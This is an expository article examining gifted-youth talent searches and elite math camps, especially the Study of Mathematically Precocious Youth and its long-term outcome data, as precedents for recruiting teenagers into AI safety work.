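# Gifted-youth talent searches and elite math camps as precedents for AI safety recruitment

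## What talent searches and math camps are, and the argument from them to AI safety

A talent search is a program that invites able pupils, usually aged 12 or 13, to sit a test made for older students and offers courses or advice to the high scorers. The modern form began at Johns Hopkins University in the early 1970s and spread across the United States within about ten years. Elite math camps are smaller and take somewhat older pupils. Arnold Ross, a number theorist, opened his summer program in 1957. The Research Science Institute, where high-school students do research projects, opened in 1984, and PROMYS, a number theory program at Boston University, opened in 1989.

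AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some people who want more researchers in the field treat talent searches and math camps as a model. Their plan is to find mathematically strong teenagers early, teach them well, and interest some of them in AI safety before they settle on a career. The plan could fail at several points.

### The first talent search

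In the summer of 1968, Doris Lidtke, a computer science professor, noticed that the outstanding student in her program at Johns Hopkins was a 12-year-old named Joseph Bates. She told Julian Stanley, a Hopkins professor who specialized in the theory of testing. Stanley (2005) recalled in *A quiet revolution* that he hesitated at first, and he did not meet Bates until January 1969. Having little else to go on, he gave Bates, by then 13, a set of college-entrance tests, including the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), which Americans normally take in their last two years of high school. Bates scored within the range of students entering selective colleges.

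Stanley then looked for a high school that would let a ninth-grader take mostly eleventh- and twelfth-grade honors courses, but principals thought the proposal ridiculous. So in the autumn of 1969 Bates, still 13, became a regular student at Johns Hopkins. He started with calculus, physics and computer science, which Stanley and Bates's parents feared would be too hard for him. At 17 he had a bachelor's and a master's degree and was a doctoral student at Cornell. A second boy, Jonathan Edwards, heard about Bates and insisted on the same treatment. He entered at 13 in 1970 and also did well.

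Stanley knew that two boys were a small sample. The new Spencer Foundation in Chicago, which had plenty of money and no established applicants, gave him $266,100 over five years to study a larger one, based on a proposal of four and a half pages. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) officially began on September 1, 1971, according to Stanley's *Introduction* (1983). In March 1972, his team gave the mathematical part of the SAT to 450 seventh- and eighth-graders, mostly from the Baltimore area.

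The search soon grew too large for the people running it, so they handed it over to what is now the Center for Talented Youth at Johns Hopkins. Duke, Northwestern and the University of Denver set up their own searches. In 2004 about 85,000 pupils entered the Hopkins search and nearly 10,000 took its summer courses. SMPY continued as a follow-up study, now at Vanderbilt University, with more than 5,000 participants, most of them middle-aged.

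Stanley used his searches to find gifted pupils he could help move ahead faster. Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who began tracking some 1,500 high-IQ Californian pupils in 1921, had mostly just watched them grow up. In *Finding Intellectually Talented Youths and Helping Them Educationally* (1985), Stanley called finding such pupils "necessary but not in itself sufficient". He helped them mainly through acceleration, which included skipped grades, early college courses, and three-week summer classes that could cover years of school mathematics.

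### Why AI safety organizations look to teenagers

The AI safety field is young and short of qualified people. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer is looking for. According to the guide, the best people in the field are also considerably more productive than their peers, and AI companies can outbid safety organizations for them. If that is right, it is worth putting a lot of effort into finding even one exceptional recruit.

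Funders have acted on this reasoning. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) reports that her team at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on global catastrophic risks, chiefly from AI, and to support them there. She argues that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to join the field for life nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution. She adds that this depends on how good the persuader's own work would have been and on how easily talented people change their plans.

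The multiplier argument does not require the friend to be 16. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made the case for reaching people young in a 2021 call for outreach projects. Its staff guessed that people take up new ideas more readily while they are young and have fewer commitments. They had also surveyed about 200 people whom their advisers considered promising, and asked when each had first encountered effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many AI safety researchers came to the subject through that movement. The average age was 20, and about a quarter had encountered the ideas by 18. This is modest evidence for recruiting in high school. Most of the respondents had recently made career changes that the funder approved of, so the survey cannot show how many teenagers heard the same ideas and were not interested.

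In the call, Open Philanthropy asked for programs for people aged 15 to 25, including those "unusually gifted in STEM, economics, philosophy, writing, speaking, or debate". It also warned that such programs could harm young people by putting them in environments where they had bad experiences. It had already supported programs including SPARC, a two-week summer camp for 30 to 35 mathematically gifted high-school students. AI researchers and safety advocates founded SPARC in 2012.

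Other attempts borrowed from the older programs more openly. In 2019 the managers of a grantmaking fund recommended spending $28,000 on copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel about clear thinking, for the winners of two international mathematical Olympiads for secondary-school students. A private donor eventually paid, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). The Atlas Fellowship offered high-school students scholarships and a summer program in California. Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* (2023) describes the fellowship's work as developing "large-scale talent search and scholarship programs". Open Philanthropy initially recommended $5 million for the fellowship and another $2 million in April 2023, but it was winding down by that November.

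Enthusiasm has since become more uneven. Two calls replaced the 2021 one, and one of them, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, gives examples of projects for law students, software engineers, economists and mid-career professionals, but none for school pupils. Yet Bergal still considers workshops for young people "extremely neglected relative to their historic impact".

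### The argument in five premises

People who cite talent searches and camps as precedents rarely write the whole argument down. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. Tests and contests in the teens pick out people who are far likelier than others to do important work later.
2. Programs add to what those people would have done anyway.
3. A program can change which field they enter.
4. AI safety needs the abilities that the tests and contests select for.
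5. The recruits' work arrives in time to matter.

Famous alumni are relevant mainly to the first premise, though people often cite them to support the second. In *How to raise a genius*, Clynes (2016) lists the mathematician Terence Tao, Mark Zuckerberg, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Lady Gaga among the people who passed through the Hopkins center. The announcement for a seminar at Stanford, *Nurturing Africa's AI Leaders through Math Olympiad* (2026), calls Olympiad education "a powerful pipeline for exceptional AI talent" and then mentions notable alumni. A small invented example shows why such lists prove so little.

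Suppose a camp admits 100 teenagers and 50 of them later earn doctorates, compared with 2 in 100 people in the general population. The camp's *hit rate*, the share of selected young people who later reach a given level of achievement, is 50 percent. This comparison does not show what effect the camp had, because nobody can observe how many of the same teenagers would have earned doctorates if they had stayed home.

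Suppose 45 of the hundred would have earned doctorates without the camp. Then the *program effect*, the difference between what participants achieve and what they would have achieved without the program, is 5 doctorates. The *selection effect*, the part of alumni success that comes from who was admitted, is 43, which is 45 minus the 2 that a random hundred would have earned. The brochure would look the same if the number without the camp were 20 or 55. At 20, the program effect would be 30. At 55, the camp would have reduced the number of doctorates by 5.

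*Coverage* is the share of eventual high achievers who were selected when they were young. If the camp's country has 250,000 people of the same age and 2 in 100 earn doctorates, that makes 5,000 doctorates, of which the camp's 50 are 1 percent. A selection process can easily have a high hit rate and low coverage, and raising the bar for admission tends to increase the hit rate and reduce coverage. Low coverage may not matter if the field needs a few dozen exceptional researchers, but it matters a great deal if the person with the crucial idea is as likely to be among the other 4,950.

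Supporters of AI safety recruitment sometimes adjust for what people would have done anyway. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people reached by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, now work full-time in the field. It then supposes that the courses made each of them only around 10 percent more likely to join, and credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The adjustment is sensible, but the 10 percent is an assumption, and halving it would halve the estimate.

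Part of the argument would hold even if the programs had no effect on doctorates. A camp might make its pupils no more accomplished but still lead some of them into a different line of work, which could matter more for AI safety than making them more accomplished. A camp that made its pupils much better mathematicians would do nothing for AI safety if they all went into algebraic geometry.

Because it recruits for one field, the AI safety plan has to influence which field pupils choose, which SMPY did not try to do. Stanley wanted able pupils to go further and faster in whatever suited them. The protégés he was proudest of in 1983 included one who had taken a doctorate in finance, another who was moving from physics into biophysics, and a third who had combined a mathematics degree with the piano.

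Some people's careers seem to fit the third premise. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14 and at 17 or 18 attended ESPR, a summer program that also recruits from Olympiads. He still expected to go into finance. He settled on AI safety after involvement with a student group at Cambridge, a call with a careers adviser and a year of internships. The camp may have been essential, or the student group might have started him on the same path later without it. Bergal says she chose her cases partly because they made good examples. In her team's 2023 survey of 329 people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so, 7 named ESPR among their four main influences and 82 named a university group. These counts don't show which has more influence per person reached, because far fewer people attend ESPR than have access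 to a university group.

Much AI safety research is technical, which supports the fourth premise, but the field may be more short of other kinds of workers. Two organizations that train people for the field estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will go through AI safety programs in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows in all other kinds of work. 80,000 Hours describes a shortage of experienced managers and of people to run the programs, and a test of mathematical reasoning at 13 was not designed to identify either group.

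Timing is the one premise that the older programs never had to worry about. Stanley could wait thirty years to see what became of his pupils. Buck Shlegeris's *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020) calculates that if work loses 10 percent of its value with each year of delay, recruiting someone at the start of high school is worth about 66 percent as much as recruiting someone at the start of college, because the younger recruit starts work four years later. He thought that cheaper recruitment might make up the difference. For recruits around seventh grade, the age of the talent searches, the same calculation gives 53 percent.

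Short AI timelines would also make the delay a bigger problem than a steady discount implies. A pupil who attends a camp at 16 in the summer of 2027 will finish an ordinary bachelor's degree in about 2033. One commenter on Bergal's post expects AI to outperform top human experts around 2028 and would already give less priority to the early stages of recruitment. Another replied that people do not need five years of research experience to be useful, especially now that AI models can fill gaps in what they know. On that view, a camper might contribute at 19, before finishing a degree, but the third premise would have to hold soon after the camp.

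## How able teenagers are found: above-level tests, contests and problem sets

The first premise, that tests and contests can pick out promising teenagers, requires a way to tell very able pupils apart. Ordinary school tests do this badly because their questions suit the average pupil in a grade. The strongest pupils get nearly everything right, so nobody can tell how difficult a question they could answer. Psychologists call this "hitting the ceiling" of a test, according to *Academic Talent Search*, a page for parents from the University of Iowa's Belin-Blank Center. Talent searches get around the problem by using *above-level tests*, which are tests made for older students.

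### Two pupils at the 99th percentile

Suppose two seventh-graders, Maya and Daniel, take a 50-question math test written for their grade. Maya gets 49 right and Daniel gets 50, which puts both at the 99th percentile. Maya's one mistake could be a slip, so their teacher has no reason to treat them differently. Then both take the math section of the SAT, which is scored from 200 to 800. Maya scores 500 and Daniel scores 750.

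David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, the psychologists who run SMPY, report in *Intellectual Precocity* that an SAT score of 500 by age 13 used to put a pupil in the top 1 in 200 of the age group, and 700 in the top 1 in 10,000. In a state with 200,000 seventh-graders, about 2,000 would share the 99th percentile on the grade-level test, about 1,000 would score at least 500 on the SAT, and only about 20 would reach 700. Maya may be ready for algebra a year early and Daniel for much more than that, but the school test did not show this difference.

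Lubinski and Benbow estimate that the top 1 percent of people span over a third of the whole range of ability. So few people can span so much of it because the range is the distance between the lowest and highest scores, and people at the extremes score far apart.

The pupil's age matters as much as the difficulty of the test. If SMPY had given the same pupils the same SAT at 17 or 18, nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum, and the differences between their scores would again have disappeared. Even at 12, a few pupils reach the SAT's maximum score. Adaptive tests, which give harder questions after each right answer, do not fully solve the problem either. *Above-Grade-Level Assessment*, from Northwestern University's Center for Talent Development, warns that they can give limited information about advanced learners.

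A hard test may also measure something different in a younger pupil. Most 12-year-olds have not studied much of the algebra and geometry on the SAT, so they have to reason their way to answers that a 17-year-old might remember. This argument is weaker for a pupil who has had a tutor. ASMSA, a public boarding school in Arkansas that runs a talent search, offers no preparation for its test and discourages intense studying, but families can still buy preparation elsewhere.

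### The two-stage search and its cut-offs

A traditional talent search starts with the standardized tests that schools already give. Pupils qualify if they score at or above the 97th percentile for their grade, or in some cases the 95th, according to the Davidson Institute's *Discovering Highly Gifted Students*. The search invites these pupils to take the SAT or the ACT, the two main American college-entrance tests. It then sends each test-taker's family a report comparing the pupil's scores with those of others the same age.

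A generous cutoff makes sense for the first stage. In the state with 200,000 seventh-graders, a cutoff at the 97th percentile admits about 6,000 pupils to the second stage, and nearly all of them will score far below 700. Each gives up a Saturday morning and pays a fee. A stricter cutoff would spare some of them this, but it would also exclude a future high scorer who had a bad day on the school test.

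The second stage has separate cut-offs for mathematics and verbal reasoning. The verbal equivalents of 500 and 700 on SAT-Math were 430 and 630. These figures apply to the SAT before the College Board rescaled it in the mid-1990s, so the same score on a recent SAT is not equally rare.

A few months of growth and schooling make a difference at this age, which complicates the cut-offs. The Study of Exceptional Talent, a Johns Hopkins program for the highest scorers, required 700 on either part before the 13th birthday, plus 10 points for each month or part of a month after it. A pupil who sat the test two months and two weeks after turning 13 therefore needed 730.

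One high score was enough to place a pupil in the very top group, so its members had quite varied strengths. Lubinski and Benbow describe 320 SMPY participants and 259 from Duke University's talent search who reached the 1-in-10,000 level in mathematics or verbal reasoning. Some with extreme mathematics scores had verbal scores only around the cut-off for the top 1 percent. Anyone recruiting mathematicians or writers from such a group would have to look at both scores.

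### The searches that still run in 2026

The classic talent search, in which a 12-year-old takes the official SAT on a weekend, no longer exists because the College Board bars students under 13 from registering for weekend sittings (*Special Circumstances*). The rule took effect with the August 2021 test. The College Board said at the time that federal regulations prevent children under 13 from creating the online account required to register. Its *SAT Testing Rules* (2026) still require test takers to sign in with such an account. The Study of Exceptional Talent, which had relied entirely on the SAT, suspended admissions in 2021 for pupils tested after that summer.

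Duke announced in October 2020 that it was closing its program. NAGC (2020), the American association for gifted education, credited the program with serving over three million students in more than 40 years. Iowa's Belin-Blank Center does not currently offer above-level tests and refers families to Johns Hopkins, Northwestern, Baylor and Western Kentucky.

All four programs use substitutes for the weekend SAT, at least for younger pupils. The Johns Hopkins Center for Talented Youth uses two tests of its own, which the testing company Prometric administers. Northwestern's Center for Talent Development announced in its *CTD Assessment Guide for Families and Educators* (2022) that it was dropping the name Midwest Academic Talent Search, but it still tests above grade level. Its *CTD Assessments for Schools* lists tests that imitate the college-entrance exams. Baylor TIP's *Assessments for Admission*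 describes two tests that pupils can take at home. Western Kentucky University's *The Talent Identification Program of Kentucky* describes a search that began after Duke's closed.

| Search | Tests | School grades |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Talented Youth | School and College Ability Test (verbal and quantitative) | 2–12 |
| | Spatial Test Battery | 5–12 |
| Northwestern's Center for Talent Development | Cognitive Abilities Test | 2–9 |
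| | Imitations of the PSAT and PreACT, which are preparatory versions of the SAT and ACT | 4–6 |
| | Imitations of the SAT and ACT | 7–9 |
| Baylor TIP | Indicator of Academic Readiness, in two levels | 4–8 |
| Western Kentucky University | Iowa Assessments | 4–6 |
| | ACT | 7–8 |
| ASMSA | ACT | 7–8 |

Demand for above-level tests seems healthy. Kentucky added its test for grades 4 to 6 this autumn. The Davidson Institute's *Eligibility Assessment Partnership* arranges testing through Northwestern for applicants to the institute's own programs. It filled all four of its autumn 2026 sessions for grades 3 to 5. Pupils in Greece and Cyprus can take the Johns Hopkins tests in Greek or English, according to CTY Greece's *Exams*.

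The change of tests makes talent searches harder to cite as a precedent. SMPY's long follow-ups cover pupils who took the old SAT before they turned 13. A newer test may sort pupils just as well, but not enough time has passed to see what its high scorers do at 40 or 50.

### Contests, problem sets and applications

Camps mostly look for older pupils and choose them in other ways. Mathematical Olympiads use a series of timed rounds. In the United States, a pupil usually starts with a contest of 25 multiple-choice questions in 75 minutes, or three minutes per question. High scorers go on to a round of 15 questions in three hours, or 12 minutes each. The best of those reach the national Olympiad, which has six problems that require full proofs and allows nine hours over two days, or 90 minutes per problem. The International Mathematical Olympiad has the same number of problems and the same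 total time.

Time pressure is greatest in the first round, so a pupil who thinks slowly and deeply might do well on the later proofs but never reach them. Contests also reward coaching, because past papers are public, the problems come from a few areas of school-level mathematics, and certain techniques recur. A pupil who has a trainer, or whose school has a strong mathematics team, has a large advantage over an equally able pupil who discovers the contest at 16. Rewarding preparation has some value, though, since years of voluntary practice are a fair sign of motivation.

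Ross and PROMYS send applicants problems to work on at home, over weeks if they like, and ask for written explanations. A timed contest, to take an invented example, might instead ask how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are the difference of two squares, counting 0 as a square. A well-trained contestant remembers that a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). The two factors are both odd or both even, so their product is odd or a multiple of 4. She checks that all such numbers work, adds 50 odd numbers to 25 multiples of 4, and writes down 75 within two minutes.

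A problem set might instead ask which whole numbers are differences of two squares, and why. An applicant who has never seen the factorization can start with examples, such as 3 = 4 − 1, 5 = 9 − 4, 7 = 16 − 9 and 8 = 9 − 1. He notices that 2, 6 and 10 never appear, guesses the rule, and spends several evenings on a proof. If he enjoys this, he may ask about sums of squares on his own. Whoever reads his solution can see how he handles being stuck and whether he knows the difference between a pattern and a proof.

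A problem-set application is close to a sample of the work at the camp. PROMYS's *What We Do* describes six weeks of "intensive efforts to prove fundamental mathematical ideas". The application rewards persistence and clear writing much more than speed, but it also favors applicants with free evenings and a quiet place to work. Cheating is hard to police because a parent or tutor can help, and AI models can now solve problems of this kind. The College Board bans chatbots and smart glasses from its test rooms, but a camp can't supervise applicants working at home. Interviews about the submitted solutions would catch some of the cheating, though they would take a lot of staff time.

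The Research Science Institute asks for test scores, school records, essays and recommendations from teachers. This suits a research program, because essays and letters can show what a test cannot, such as that a pupil spent a year on an experiment that kept failing. But they also favor applicants with access to mentors. A teenager whose parents know a professor can spend the summer before applying in a laboratory, write an essay about it and ask a scientist for a letter. A pupil at a small rural school may be just as able but have a teacher who has never written such a letter.

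These judgments come from how each method works. A better test would assess the same applicants by a timed contest, by a problem set, and by their essays and letters, then measure how much the three lists of winners overlapped.

### Pupils with strong spatial ability

Spatial ability is skill at picturing objects and turning or rearranging them in the mind. The SAT, contests and essays do not test it directly. A common estimate is that mathematical and verbal tests miss about half of the people in the top 1 percent for spatial ability. The share missed depends on a search's cutoff scores, because a lower cutoff in mathematics admits more pupils whose greatest strength is spatial.

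SMPY has some evidence on what a spatial test would add. In the late 1970s it gave spatial tests designed for high-school seniors to 563 talent search participants who had reached the top 1 percent on the SAT by age 13. By age 48, 160 of them had published refereed work or secured a patent. The researchers sorted these 160 by type of achievement: 65 had publications in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 35 in biology or medicine, and 27 in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences, while 33 had only patents. Lubinski and Benbow report that the SAT scores from age 13 accounted for 10.5 percent of the variation between the four groups, and the spatial scores for another 7.5 percent.

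The patent holders tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal ability, and people who published in the humanities or social sciences tended to be the reverse. Those who published in science and mathematics tended to be high in mathematical, verbal and spatial ability.

This is good evidence that spatial scores help predict which kind of work an able person will do, but weaker evidence that talent searches lose future inventors by not testing spatial ability. The analysis compared people who had all achieved something, so it cannot show whether spatial ability raised their chances of doing so. Everyone in the sample had also qualified on the SAT, so it included none of the spatially strong pupils whom the SAT misses. Johns Hopkins now offers its Spatial Test Battery as a separate way to qualify, so researchers may eventually be able to follow some of these pupils.

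### Pupils whom nobody puts forward

A search that relies on sign-ups can find a pupil only if a parent or teacher has heard of it and thinks the pupil should try, which is a more basic weakness than its choice of test. The best evidence comes from younger children. Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, studied what happened when a large Florida school district began to test every second-grader. A local newspaper identified the district as Broward County, according to the education news site K-12 Dive.

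Under Florida law, a child needed an IQ of at least 130, roughly the top 2 percent, to qualify as gifted. Children who received free or reduced-price school lunches, or who were learning English, could qualify with an IQ of 116. Even with this lower threshold, Black and Hispanic pupils made up only 28 percent of the district's gifted third-graders in the early 2000s, compared with 60 percent of all its pupils. Thirteen ordinary elementary schools had no gifted third-graders.

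Until 2005, parents and teachers decided which children to refer for an IQ test. In spring 2005, the district had every second-grader take a nonverbal reasoning test, which took less than an hour in the classroom. Children who scored at least 130, or 115 if they belonged to the group with the lower threshold, could then take a full IQ test with a district psychologist. Parents and teachers could still refer children, and the IQ needed to qualify did not change.

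Card and Giuliano compared about 40,000 third-graders from the two years before the change with about 38,000 from the two years after it. The last column of the table adjusts for the trend over time and uses odds, the number of children identified as gifted divided by the number not identified. Because so few children qualify, the odds and the rate rise by nearly the same proportion.

| Third-graders | Gifted, 2004–2005 | Gifted, 2006–2007 | Rise in odds, adjusted for trend |
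|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3% | 5.5% | 45% |
| Poorer pupils and English learners | 1.4% | 4.3% | 174% |
| Other pupils | 5.1% | 6.6% | 11% (not statistically significant) |
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% | 118% |
| White | 5.8% | 7.6% | 12% (not statistically significant) |

With the same adjustment, screening raised the share of third-graders identified as gifted by 1.5 percentage points, or roughly 570 children over two years. This implies that the old system would have missed more than a quarter of the gifted pupils in the later cohorts.

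The screening program very probably caused the gain. In a matched group of schools elsewhere in Florida, the share of students identified as gifted rose only from 3.5 to 3.7 percent over the same period. When money became tight in the recession, the district cut its budget for IQ testing in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010. By 2011 its gifted share was back at the 2004–2005 level, which suggests that parents and teachers had not learned from the program to spot able children for themselves.

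Among the poorer pupils and English learners, the newly identified children had an average IQ of around 124, about the same as those whom parents and teachers would have referred anyway. But their scores on the state's reading and mathematics tests were about a third of a standard deviation lower. Parents and teachers seem to have overlooked children who were equally able but did less well at school. Language probably mattered too, since only 30 percent of the newly identified children in this group had English-speaking parents.

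Advocates generalize from this. An article in Phi Delta Kappan, a magazine for educators, argues that standardized tests find able pupils better than adults' judgment does, as long as every pupil takes them. That may well be right, but according to TEMPO's *Universal Screening for Gifted Education*, only one quasi-experimental study, Card and Giuliano's, has examined universal screening directly.

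Much of the increase also came from the lower bar for poorer pupils. Only 20 percent of the newly identified children in that group had an IQ of 130 or more, so a single bar for everyone would have found far fewer of them. The study covers 7- and 8-year-olds in roughly the top few percent, and nobody has shown how many 13-year-olds at the 1-in-10,000 level never hear of a talent search. The number could be small if such pupils are hard to overlook, or large if many attend schools where no one would know what to do with them.

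The missed pupils may have had a lot to gain. *Disadvantaged Students in Gifted Programs* (Card, Chyn and Giuliano, 2026), a more recent study of a large Florida district, compared disadvantaged pupils just above the qualifying IQ score with those just below it. It found that boys in the gifted program were 60 percent more likely to enroll in college.

Some programs have tried to widen access. Johns Hopkins offers certain courses to pupils who have no test scores, and Northwestern lets schools arrange the testing so that families don't have to find it. PROMYS runs a four-week day program in Boston for high-school students from low-income backgrounds and schools in high-needs districts. These efforts reach pupils who would never have requested a problem set, though a school or a family still has to start the process.

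## What became of the people SMPY identified

Above-level tests can distinguish among very able 12-year-olds, but recruiters also need to know whether those differences still matter in adulthood. SMPY has followed its first pupils for about 40 years. By almost any measure of career success, they have done far better than Americans in general, and those with the highest scores have done best. The records are weaker evidence of what caused these differences.

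### The five cohorts

Stanley originally planned to follow up with his pupils once, after they left high school, but the project grew into a study meant to last 50 years. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes five cohorts. Pupils in the first three qualified by meeting the cutoff on either the math or the verbal section of the SAT.

| Cohort | People | Years identified | Age | How they qualified |
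|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,188 | 1972–1974 | 12–13 | 390 in math or 370 in verbal (top 1 in 100) |
| 2 | 778 | 1976–1979 | 12 | 500 in math or 430 in verbal (top 1 in 200) |
| 3 | 501 | 1980–1983 | 12 | 700 in math or 630 in verbal (top 1 in 10,000) |
| 4 | 1,130 | 1992–1997 | 12–14 | A score in the top 3% on some part of a school achievement test |
| 5 | 714 | 1992 | 23–25 | In the first two years of a top American graduate program in math, science or engineering |

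The first cohort came mostly from Maryland, the second from the mid-Atlantic states, the third from the whole country and the fourth mainly from the Midwest. SMPY added the graduate students partly to check how well talent searches identify future scientists.

The researchers aim to survey the talent-search pupils at about 18, 23, 33, 50 and 65. More than 80 percent of the third cohort replied in their mid-30s, and 69 percent did so at about 50. For the midlife survey of the first two cohorts, the researchers report a response rate of 72 percent, averaged over different ways of calculating it. The 1,650 people in that survey are 56 percent of the 2,966 originally in those cohorts. Some of the others may not have been eligible, because the researchers describe everyone in the survey as having been in the top 1 percent in mathematics.

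### The 1970s cohorts at midlife

*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports on 1,037 men and 613 women whom SMPY identified. They answered a survey in 2012 and early 2013, when the first cohort averaged 53 years old and the second 48. Of the whole group, 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university, 2.3 percent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4 percent were attorneys at major firms or organizations. Together they had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles, obtained 681 patents and won $358 million in research grants.

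A few people account for much of the totals, so the percentages are more informative. About 8 percent of the group had a patent, so the 681 patents belong to roughly 130 people. Around 22 men in the first cohort received $241 million from the National Institutes of Health, two-thirds of all the grant money.

About a third of the participants had a doctorate, which in SMPY's reports includes medical and law degrees. Just under 2 percent of American adults had one. Eight percent of participants had patents, compared with about 1 percent of adults. Part of the difference may be because successful people were easier to find and happier to reply. But even if nobody outside the survey had a patent, the rate for all 2,966 original members would still be above 4 percent.

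Still, three-quarters of the group had never published a refereed article. A program that selected pupils at this level to become researchers would have to expect most of them to do something else.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who joined the study at 11, reviewed the results on his blog. He was startled that 15 percent of his cohort counted as chief executives, and wondered whether this included people who ran their own small businesses. He also doubted the income figures, which implied that hardly any of the married men earned more than $400,000. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell later corrected the labels, because they had printed the cutoff for the top tenth of earners as the cutoff for the top hundredth. Gelman also objected to the decimal places, since chance alone could move a figure like 4.1 percent by about a point in either direction.

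### The top 1 in 10,000

The third cohort is closer to the people AI safety recruiters hope to find. *Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) reports that 320 members of the cohort, followed into their early 20s, were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the rate in the general population.

In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (2006), Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared SMPY participants with the graduate students, a harder group to outperform than the general population. They surveyed 380 members of the third cohort at an average age of 33.6 and 586 of the graduate students, who were about two years older. SMPY had selected the cohort on a single test score before age 13, whereas the graduate students had already been through college and won places in leading science programs.

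The talent-search group and the former graduate students were about equally likely to have tenure-track jobs at the 50 highest-ranked American universities. Of those with such jobs, 22 percent of the talent-search group were already full professors, compared with 6.5 percent of the former graduate students. The talent-search group also had more people with very high incomes. More of the former graduate students had doctorates (78 percent, compared with 52 percent) and patents (27 percent, compared with 15 percent).

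The researchers also counted people as successful if they had a medical degree, an income of at least $100,000, or a tenure-track job at a top-50 university. By this measure, 43 percent of the talent-search group succeeded, compared with 30 percent of the other group. But the measure favored the talent-search group, because people in the other group had enrolled in physics or engineering doctorates and were unlikely to become physicians.

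SMPY surveyed both groups again in 2017 and 2018, when they were about 50. About a fifth of each group were tenured professors at research universities, Fortune 500 executives, leading lawyers, heads of hospital divisions or senior government officials. The groups differed much more in the kind of work they did. About 74 percent of the former graduate students had a refereed publication in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 24 percent of the talent-search group. A recruiter looking for technical researchers would have found a much higher proportion of them among the graduate students, but 12 years later.

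The exact numbers depend on how the researchers collected them. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) reports that 142 of 320 members of the third cohort, or 44 percent, had doctorates. The 2006 figure was 52 percent of 380, from the same survey. All 320 had answered it, so both figures can be right only if 57 of the other 60 people had doctorates. The two teams probably counted degrees differently. By about age 50 the figure was 53 percent, so "around half" seems safe.

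Kell and colleagues used Google to find out what the 320 participants were doing at about age 38. They found surgeons, vice presidents of international banks and a lawyer for a Fortune 500 company, but also family doctors in private practice and a lawyer for a city of nearly 150,000 people. These are successful careers, but many are ordinary for people with professional degrees.

### The Duke sample

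SMPY's results might have been peculiar to Stanley's searches, so *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel, Kell and colleagues, 2016) examined 259 people who had reached the same 1-in-10,000 level in Duke University's talent search. They were tested in the 1980s and 1990s, and the researchers used web searches to find out what they had achieved by 40, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers confirm link between high test scores in adolescence and adult accomplishments* (2016). Lubinski and Benbow compared the results with those for SMPY's group of 320.

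| Achievement | Duke | SMPY |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 37% | 44% |
| Tenure at any college or university | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| At least one patent | 9% | 15% |
| At least one refereed publication | 39% | 24% |

Duke's pupils did somewhat less well on most measures, but still far better than the general population. With samples of this size, the difference in doctorates could be chance. The publication figures probably reflect how researchers searched more than how much people published. When SMPY asked members of its third cohort directly at about age 50, 45 percent reported a refereed publication. Some of the increase over the earlier figure came from 12 more years of work, but the earlier search had probably missed many publications.

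The replication makes it much less likely that the first result was a fluke of one program, but it is not fully independent because researchers from SMPY and Duke carried it out together. Both programs offered their high scorers summer courses, so the Duke sample cannot show what such pupils would have done without the courses.

People in the Duke sample led very different lives. One held 43 patents, another had argued more than 10 cases before the US Supreme Court, and a third earned over $100,000 a year playing poker.

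### Whether ability stops mattering above a threshold

Many people believe what psychologists call the threshold hypothesis, that ability matters only up to a point. Beyond that point, they think, persistence, originality or luck decides which scientists succeed. If the hypothesis were true, a talent search would gain little by separating pupils who score 700 from those who score 500.

Lubinski and Benbow argue that earlier studies seemed to support a threshold because their designs could not have detected anything else. A fair study, they say, has four requirements:

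- a test hard enough to separate people within the top 1 percent
- a large sample
- achievements rare enough that many able people will not reach them
- enough years for careers to develop

Among men in the first two cohorts, rare achievements distinguished the groups more clearly than college degrees did. At midlife, 90 percent of the first cohort and 97 percent of the more select second cohort had at least a bachelor's degree. Seven percent of the first cohort had patents, compared with 17 percent of the second.

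To test the hypothesis, the researchers divided more than 2,300 SMPY participants, all in the top 1 percent, into quarters by their combined math and verbal SAT scores at age 13. More than 25 years later, they counted the people in each quarter who had a doctorate, a scientific or literary publication, a patent, or an income in the top 5 percent nationally. The top quarter did much better than the bottom quarter, although the bottom quarter was still well above the national average.

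Admission to better universities may help high scorers' careers, but it cannot account for all of the gap. Lubinski and Benbow report that the gap remained when researchers controlled for people's level of education and the quality of their university.

The surveys at about 50 show a similar gradient across cohorts. These percentages combine SMPY's figures for men and women.

| Achievement by about 50 | Top 1 in 100 | Top 1 in 200 | Top 1 in 10,000 |
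|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 30% | 39% | 53% |
| At least one refereed publication | 21% | 32% | 45% |
| At least one patent | 5% | 13% | 16% |
| Tenure at a research university | 3% | 5% | 11% |

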